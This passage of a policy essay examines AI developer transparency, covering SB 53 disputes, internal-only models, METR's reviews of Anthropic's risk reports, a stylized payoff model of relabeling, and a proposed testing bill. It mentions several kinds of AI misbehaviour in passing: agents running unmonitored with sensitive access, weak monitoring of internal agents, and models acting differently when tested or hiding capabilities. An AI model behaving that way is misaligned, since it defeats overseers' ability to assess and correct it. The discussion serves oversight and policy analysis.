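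OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

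The timing counts against OpenAI, because it clarified the rule only when it released a model that might have broken it. But it made the clarification public, and critics knew about the possible violation because OpenAI had announced the "high" rating itself. A company trying to hide the model's capabilities would more likely have rated it lower. In February the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. If it found a violation, the fines could reach millions of dollars.

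No report went missing in this case, but readers learned that a "high" rating was less informative than they had supposed. The dispute also gives companies a reason to promise less in their safety plans, because a more detailed plan can be violated in more ways. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, noted that SB 53 requires little of companies, which write their own plans and may change them, so long as they do not violate the plans or lie about them.

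*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a related charge that Calvin made against Anthropic, along with Dario Amodei's reply. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. Calvin said it was the first company to add a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework", with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the second document as necessary for flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable, because a company still learning to manage these risks will have to revise its policies and may not want a lawsuit over each revision. But if Calvin is right, the document the state can enforce does not bind Anthropic on models that only its own staff use.

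### Models that only employees use

In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased system it called "Model 2", which it judged slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders know this because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered unreleased models. The company also disclosed things that made it look bad. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several, including an instance in which AI agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

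SB 53 requires less than this. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, but the public has no right to see it. The Hugging Face hack showed that an incident involving models still in testing may trigger no disclosure.

Someone who follows only product launches will date an advance too late. Brinsa describes how METR addressed this in its work at Anthropic by recording when each model became available to most employees. METR could then place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as its public models. Brinsa argues that the delay between an internal advance and its disclosure matters more once a model helps build its successor, because the next generation may be well under way before outsiders hear about the last one.

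Several companies have voluntarily let outsiders examine the risks from their internal AI agents, but any of them could refuse next time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of these risks for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected systems in use, though METR had not verified this.

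### What the withheld examples changed

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives some idea of how public and private knowledge can differ. It draws on the internal version of the report to assess Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had intended.

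Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring. The examples removed one reason for the overall judgment that the risk was low, but did not reverse it.

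The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Unlike most of the governments in the earlier cases, Anthropic allowed the publication of an unflattering finding that it could have blocked.

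If limited ability is the main reason to think a model is safe, people need to know how capable it is. If a developer described a stronger model as an ordinary upgrade and published no new test results, readers might still believe the risk was low when the model's abilities were no longer limited enough to justify that belief.

The terms were different for the assessment METR published in November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". People who want to prevent a race to superintelligence might well approve of that reason, because they would not want a rival to learn the methods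 either.

Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers at least knew what kind of information was missing. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safe. It did so midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism.

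### Torture that leaves no marks

If outsiders watch developers more closely, developers may move their work to places where nobody is looking. In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali found a similar pattern in twentieth-century torture. Monitoring pushed torturers toward methods that leave no lasting marks, such as electric shocks, forced standing and near-drowning. Police and soldiers in democracies adopted many of these methods early because journalists, courts and campaigners were watching them, and the methods spread further as international human rights monitoring grew. The methods made it hard for victims to prove they had been tortured, since people are slower to believe a prisoner who has no scars.

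An AI developer's "marks" would be whatever outsiders look for under the rules, such as a public launch, a training run above some size or a rating of "high". A developer under pressure could avoid all of these by using a model only internally, keeping each training run small and disputing the rating. There is little evidence that any company has done this to escape monitoring. Companies also hold models back because the models are expensive to run or need more safety work, or because releasing them would help competitors. Rejali's finding is a reason to expect such evasion under a taboo, but it does not show that the evasion has begun.

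The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a stored model keeps its abilities. Nobody can later examine a bruise that never formed, but an inspector with access can run the model again, whatever the company called it. The results could still mislead the inspector, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its risk assessment, along with the possibility that its models had stronger hidden capabilities than the company believed.

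Torturers also gain nothing from publicity, while AI companies usually have to advertise what their models can do in order to sell them. This should limit concealment of most products, but it would do little to limit concealment of the research accelerator, which a company can benefit from without selling it, by using it to improve the next model.

Rejali's history of torture suggests that monitors should keep changing where they look. It doesn't show that monitoring was a mistake, since torturers who had to avoid leaving marks gave up some methods that killed and maimed people.

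### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model can illustrate when a developer would prefer relabeling to the alternatives. Its numbers are not real measurements.

A developer can continue openly, relabel the work or stop. The work is worth B to it, and doing it openly brings stigma S. Relabeling costs c, for lawyers, redesign and lost sales. There is then a chance p that somebody exposes what the developer is doing, in which case it suffers the stigma anyway, plus an extra penalty F for having concealed it. The payoffs are:

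- continuing openly: B − S
- relabeling: B − c − p(S + F)
- stopping: 0

Let B = 8, c = 1, p = 0.3 and F = 5.

| Stigma (S) | Continue openly | Relabel | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.9 | 0 | Continue openly |
| 10 | −2 | 2.5 | 0 | Relabel |
| 20 | −12 | −0.5 | 0 | Stop |

With these numbers, relabeling is the developer's best option when S is between about 3.6 and 18.3. When S is 2, everyone can see what the developer is doing. When S is 10, the developer relabels the work and the public has a 30% chance of finding out. When S is 20, the developer has stopped, so there is nothing to find. A campaign that raised the stigma from 2 to 10 and no further would leave the public less informed without stopping the work.

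If S stays at 10 and better detection raises p to 0.6, relabeling yields 8 − 1 − 0.6 × 15 = −2, so the developer stops relabeling. Once p is above about 0.54, relabeling is never the best choice, however strong the stigma is. A harsher penalty can also deter relabeling, but with p at its original 0.3 and S at 10, F would have to rise from 5 to more than 13.3.

The model leaves out competitors, among other things. Stopping has a value of 0 only if the developer ends up no worse off than before. If it would instead lose 3 because a rival took its customers, then at S = 20 relabeling would be better than stopping, since relabeling loses only 0.5. Even with p at 0.6 and S at 10, the developer would continue, because it would lose 2 rather than 3. This is one reason many people who want a ban want it to cover every developer.

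The model also leaves out time. If the chance of exposure is 30% a year, it is about 66% over three years, so a scheme that looks attractive for one product launch may be a bad choice for a long research programme. The stigma also varies with how many other companies do the same thing and whether the condemned word still means anything, so label dilution could make openness less damaging again. Finally, the model assumes that the developer knows it is concealing something. Google may have believed that its release was experimental, in which case nobody would have weighed p against F.

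### Could stigma bring more to light?

The model also holds p, the chance of exposure, fixed as the stigma S rises, and this may be its biggest flaw. If people inside a company come to think its work is shameful, some of them will tell outsiders about it. In the example, if S rose to 10 and doubled p, the company would stop the work instead of hiding it.

Some evidence supports this. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing valuable equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. That June, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. After the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, people familiar with OpenAI's methods told reporters that it often ran several model evaluations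 at once, so fast that employees sometimes struggled to keep up, which no reporting rule had required anyone to disclose.

SB 53 protects some of these people. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who report certain catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Who fits that description is also open to dispute, and an engineer who found a problem while doing other work might not.

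People who resign are a less reliable source. They can describe the models they worked on, as far as any confidentiality agreement allows, but will know nothing about the next one. If the employees who object keep leaving, those who remain may be the least likely to speak up. A company that expects leaks can also tell fewer employees what it is doing. Government lawyers wrote the 2002 torture memos in secret despite the stigma on torture, though somebody leaked the main one within two years.

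Mandatory testing would rely less on anyone's conscience. S. 2938, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers would have to hand over materials on request, including a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The tests would include attempts to get around a model's safeguards and would look for "scheming behavior", such as a model hiding its true capabilities. A developer that refused to take part, or deployed a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and Legisletter lists no progress since.

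Department officials could test a model even if its developer called it a research accelerator or a productivity tool rather than a superintelligence. The bill's testing duty applies to any "advanced" system, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Summaries of the bill differ on how it defines superintelligence, but the difference does not affect this duty. Legisletter's version includes AI that matches people across most fields, while Congress Docket's refers to superhuman performance.

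The tests would still depend on some categories. The department would have no duty to test a model trained below the compute threshold, which, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, describes most of the Claude models the company released in 2026. The bill also defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticizes the bill for requiring no disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. But according to Legisletter, a company that starts a large enough training run must take part, so officials might be able to ask about an unreleased model if they knew it existed.

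The public, including independent researchers, might learn little or nothing from the tests either, because some would be classified and the department would report its findings to developers and Congress. Legislators could still act on the findings and press for them to be published.

A reporting duty could instead begin on the date a model became available to most of a company's employees, the date METR already used for Anthropic's unreleased models. Access records would be harder to reinterpret than a word like "experimental". The rule would also have to cover any model that did a substantial share of the company's research, with "substantial" defined, because a company might otherwise avoid reporting a new model by restricting it to a small team.
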